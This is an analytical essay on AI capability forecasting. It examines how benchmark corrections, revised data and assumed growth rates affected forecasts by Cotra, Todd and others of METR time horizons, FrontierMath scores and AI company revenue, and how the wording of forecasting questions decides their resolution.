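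Known corrections need no statistical model. An evaluator who has kept the original results can recalculate the scores, as METR did when it fixed its curve fitting. Forecasters then risk correcting for the same error twice. A forecaster who had been dividing FrontierMath scores by the share of sound questions needed to stop when Epoch AI released the corrected version in June 2026. Users of industrial production data faced a similar problem after the Federal Reserve changed its procedures.

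Combining many measures may help too. Croushore describes forecasting models that extract a common factor from many economic series, so that errors in individual series partly cancel. In one such study, using original rather than revised data made little difference. The Epoch Capabilities Index could similarly reduce the effect of errors peculiar to one test, such as a faulty answer key. It protects much less against a developer training on benchmark-like problems, because that can raise a model's scores on many tests at once.

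Revision models estimated on economic statistics do not carry over to AI, because there are too few observations to re-estimate them. Faust and colleagues had 132 quarters for Canada and estimated a slope of −0.39 with a standard error of about 0.08. METR retested only 14 models in January 2026. With 14 observations and the same scatter, the standard error would be about 0.25, and Canada's slope would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, too close to say with confidence that its revisions were predictable. The 14-release model would be even harder to estimate, because it has 210 coefficients and this regression has two.

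More data would eventually solve that problem if AI revisions were alike, but they seldom are. METR's four changes in 2026 had so little in common that their average effect would not predict the effect of a fifth. Forecasters can do better by listing plausible changes, such as a new task set or a larger computing budget, and recalculating the forecast under each.

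## Forecasts made on early figures and scored afterwards

Economists can score old forecasts against decades of saved data, but most of the numerical AI forecasts scored so far are less than two years old, and some of the tests they refer to have changed since. A forecast can miss because its starting data were wrong or because it assumed the wrong rate of progress. Redoing the calculation with better data often shows which error mattered more.

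### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a backtest on past data to compare six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best language models. Two of the methods predict a score directly from the release date or from the logarithm of training compute:

score = σ(ax + b)

Here x is the date or the compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other four methods first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score:

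ability = cx + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

They measured ability by either PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the variation between models, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They scored the full methods only on frontier models, those that beat every earlier model or, for compute, every model trained with less. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

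| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step versions. One likely reason is that release date tracks improvements in training recipes as well as the growing size of training runs, which is all that compute measures. Errors in the compute estimates may also have contributed. But there were few frontier models to test on, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Some test periods lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

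They then used release dates and Elo ratings to make a forecast for January 2026, about 11 months ahead. One version was for a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and the other was for the best published setups.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
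| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | – |

On SWE-bench Verified, elicitation mattered more than the choice of method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent with the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one. The forecast date for reaching 90 percent was March 2026 with the best setups and January 2028 with the simple scaffold.

The best published score that OpenAI cited in February 2026 was 80.9 percent, so the forecast of 87 percent was about 6 points too high. That is within the method's typical error in the backtest. Progress may still have been at least as fast as predicted. The curve was fitted on the assumption that scores could approach 100 percent, but OpenAI's audit implied that faulty tasks limited them to roughly 84 percent. The total score isn't enough to determine how much of the miss came from the test and how much from the models.

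Checking the forecast of 54 percent would require running the models of January 2026 in the same simple scaffold, with the same limits, so nobody can check it with a leaderboard.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. On March 5, after joining METR, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that these numbers already seemed much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

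Her notes to the post make it possible to separate errors in the data from errors in the assumed rate. Each row below extends the trend to the end of 2026. The second and third rows are additional calculations using dates and figures she gives.

| Calculation | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 hours on January 1, doubling every 212 days (the rate since 2019) | 16 hours |
| Same, but counting from Opus 4.5's release on November 24 | 19 hours |
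| Same, but also using its Time Horizon 1.1 figure of 5 h 20 min | 20 hours |
| 5 hours on January 1, doubling every 118 days (the rate since 2024) | 43 hours |
| 5 hours on January 1, doubling every 3.5 months (the rate in 2025) | 54 hours |

Correcting the date and the starting figure raises the forecast by about a fifth, while using a more recent doubling time multiplies it by 2.6 to 3.3. Another problem with the data was that METR did not publish GPT-5.2's time horizon until February 4, although the model had come out in December. Lee describes Opus 4.6's 12 hours as twice GPT-5.2's figure, which puts GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours. Starting from 6 hours instead of 5 would raise the forecast by another fifth, still far less than changing the doubling time does.

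Cotra's median was a compromise between the slow and fast trends, but her interval was too narrow to reflect how much they differed. Both faster rates gave results above her 80th percentile. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven.

It is unclear whether she was right to change her mind in March, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. At METR's rate of 131 days per doubling, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes implied a horizon of about 8 hours by early February. If that prediction had a standard error of 0.5 doublings and the new measurement had one of 0.9 doublings, the measurement should get about 24 percent of the weight, which gives a combined estimate of 8.7 hours. The table projects this and other starting values to the end of the year.

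| Horizon in early February | Doubling every 212 days | Every 131 days | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end of METR's interval) | 16 | 30 | 45 |
| 7.6 hours (corrected for noisy task lengths) | 22 | 44 | 65 |
| 8.7 hours (weighted with the trend) | 26 | 50 | 74 |
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 35 | 68 | 102 |

At either of the faster rates, extrapolating from even the low end of METR's interval gives more than 24 hours. Cotra was therefore right to raise her forecast, but the noisy new figure was not the main reason to do so. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon at 131 days per doubling, without using the Opus 4.6 figure, would have given about 45 hours.

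Her new guess was over 100 hours, close to what you get by extending the full 12 hours at the 2025 growth rate. One measurement would not justify so large an update, but she had other reasons. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts, and 4 every time. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although those projects had unusually precise specifications.

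Cotra also questioned whether the trend would stay exponential, which no correction to the existing data could settle. Most one-hour tasks are hard to split, but people can usually divide a month of software work into parts. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any length, and measured horizons would rise faster than exponentially. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

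METR's May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 16 hours. If that is about right, growth from then on would have to slow to one doubling every 400 days or so for the best model to reach only 24 hours by the end of December. METR has not measured such slow growth over any long period, so the January median was very probably too low. The guess of over 100 hours is harder to assess because it is far above the 16-hour limit of the tasks Cotra was writing about, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a different set of tasks.

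### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares a wider range of predictions with what happened. He covers his own forecasts and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have especially good records at predicting geopolitical events. Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel in which several of these groups answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

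| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

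Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most, and his LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above those of the average expert, superforecaster and member of the public, so most other forecasters missed by even more. He judges that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, that AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace of progress, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

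Part of the apparent 62-point miss on FrontierMath comes from changes to the test. Todd made his forecast about ten months before Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems. The 94 percent score almost certainly refers to the corrected version, since only about 57 percent of the original problems in Tiers 1–3 were sound. If models get no credit on faulty problems, 94 percent on the corrected version is equivalent to about 54 percent on the original, and Todd's forecast of 32 percent on the original is equivalent to about 56 percent on the corrected version.

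Todd's forecast was therefore about 22 points too low on the original scale, or 38 points too low on the corrected one. The correction accounts for the other 24 to 40 of the 62 points, depending on the scale. It can't account for the whole miss, because the best score had already passed 32 percent in 2025, before the correction and a year before the deadline.

Bad questions are an even less likely explanation for LiveCodeBench Pro. Correcting for them would turn 23 percent into 53 only if more than half of the problems were faulty. Revenue doesn't depend on an answer key, though it can grow for reasons other than better models.

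Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. Suppose the best score on a test goes from 2 to 4 percent in a year. Adding 2 points a year gives 12 percent four years later, while repeating the first year's increase on the logit scale gives 42 percent. Both errors came from his assumptions about how progress would continue, so exact early scores would not have prevented them.

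The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to find new results. He could not have learned how wide that gap was from more accurate benchmark scores.

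*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, came closer than most. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But it projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes people look too pessimistic about progress. By October 2026, progress could already have passed a forecast for December, but a forecast that looked too high could still come true. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss. The forecasts are also not independent, since one burst of progress can exceed several of them. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were far too low. That is a small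 sample, but some of the misses are too large for early scoring to explain.

Some forecasts of slow change were correct. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

Sometimes the figure used to judge a forecast is provisional. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog TheZvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's November study of Anthropic estimated the acceleration in capabilities at about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and stressed that this share was also very uncertain. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's, and the two figures don't measure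 quite the same thing.

### Benchmark progress and work inside companies

By contrast, Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts based on benchmarks are too high. He found a gap between METR's extrapolated horizons and companies' internal data, and he estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI could complete by more than a factor of 100.

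Naam and Todd can both be right, because Todd's main examples are test scores and Naam's are tasks that people at AI companies give to AI. A model can score far above the forecast on a test and still fail at much of the work that readers took the test to represent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for its agents on internal research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates calculated from those rates by placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

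| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success rose most on the longer tasks and the curve became shallower. This may help explain why Naam, who uses 80% success, sees such slow growth in OpenAI's data. His adjusted figure is also about 16 minutes. The 80% row is less reliable because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in either group. The mix of tasks may also have changed, for example if researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved.

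A 50% horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes is about a seventh of METR's 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and the gap would probably be wider if METR could measure October's models. The gap is between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work, so it would remain even if METR had measured its horizons perfectly. METR's March correction, by contrast, fixed a calculation that gave the wrong answer for METR's own tasks.

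Some of the difference comes from METR's use of outsiders to set the human time. If an insider is ten times faster, a task that METR counts as 16 hours takes them only 1.6 hours. In that extreme case, the difference in human speed alone would be enough to explain the gap.

Success rates also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, which range from 43 percent for building research infrastructure to 69 percent for communication. If a company gave its agents more monitoring and less coding, its overall success rate could rise even if the model did not improve.

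The success rate used to define a time horizon also matters. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 post on Gary Marcus's blog, argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if a model had to succeed 80 or 95 percent of the time. This is a fair warning against treating a 50% horizon as a measure of dependable work. But very high reliability is difficult to measure. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

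The best reply to Naam is that test scores and useful work can rise together even when they are far apart. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some experimental evidence. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

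Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence than people's own impressions. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it measured a program's running time, which is easy to measure, so it does not show that equally large gains occur in work that depends on judgment. TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people much effort to fix.

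To predict work rather than scores, a forecaster can start from the measured gap between them. If the gap stays at a factor of 7 and horizons double every 131 days, the forecast moves back by about a year. If METR's horizons keep doubling every 131 days and OpenAI's every five months, the factor grows from about 7 to between 9 and 10 after another year. Naam's 80 percent figures imply that the gap grows much faster, so the forecast depends heavily on how reliable the AI has to be.

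### How question wording decides the outcome

Even a forecasting question about a single benchmark can have more than one correct answer, so its resolution rules have to specify which version of the test, which date and which evaluator's figure will count.

The version of FrontierMath used can change how a forecasting question resolves. Todd's forecast of 32 percent for the end of 2026 was too low on both the original and the corrected problems. But a question asking whether any model would exceed 60 percent would probably resolve yes on the corrected version and no on the original. He also forecast 97 percent for 2030, which models could not have reached on the original Tiers 1–3 without matching many wrong answers in the answer key. If the resolution rule names only "FrontierMath", whoever judges the question has to choose the version.

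Dates can cause the same trouble. Suppose forecasters had been asked whether METR would report a horizon of at least 14 hours by the end of February 2026. The question would resolve yes if the rules used the first published figure for Opus 4.6, and no if they allowed a month for corrections. The rules also need to specify whether a model counts from its release or from the publication of its score. GPT-5.2, for example, came out in December 2025, but its horizon wasn't published until February 2026.

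o3's score on FrontierMath depended on the evaluator, with OpenAI reporting 25 percent and Epoch AI 10 percent. A forecasting question can name an independent evaluator to avoid relying on a developer's own tests, but that evaluator may not test the model that matters. METR's record, for example, lacks GPT-5.5, so a question about "the best model" that relied on METR would be about the best model METR had tested.

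Cotra's forecast has most of these problems. When she made it, METR was using Time Horizon 1.0, on which Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 48 minutes. Her median forecast was 24 hours, five times as long. Two weeks later, METR released version 1.1, on which the same model had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Keeping the forecast at five times Opus 4.5's horizon converts her median to about 27 hours. But Costa's comparison of the two versions suggests that the new one also widens the gaps between models by about a fifth on a log scale, which would put Cotra's median at about 37 hours. Both conversions extrapolate well beyond the horizons of the models that METR measured on both versions.

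A workable rule for her question might count the highest 50% horizon that METR publishes by January 31, 2027, on Time Horizon 1.1, for a model released by the end of 2026, including any corrections made by then. The rule would also have to cover results above 16 hours. If these count only as "more than 16", they can settle a question about a 12-hour threshold but not a 24-hour one. If the judge uses METR's point estimate anyway, the result may depend on a few long tasks. Moving to the November tasks would avoid that limit, but the judge would have to convert the result to the old scale, and the choice of conversion could change who wins.
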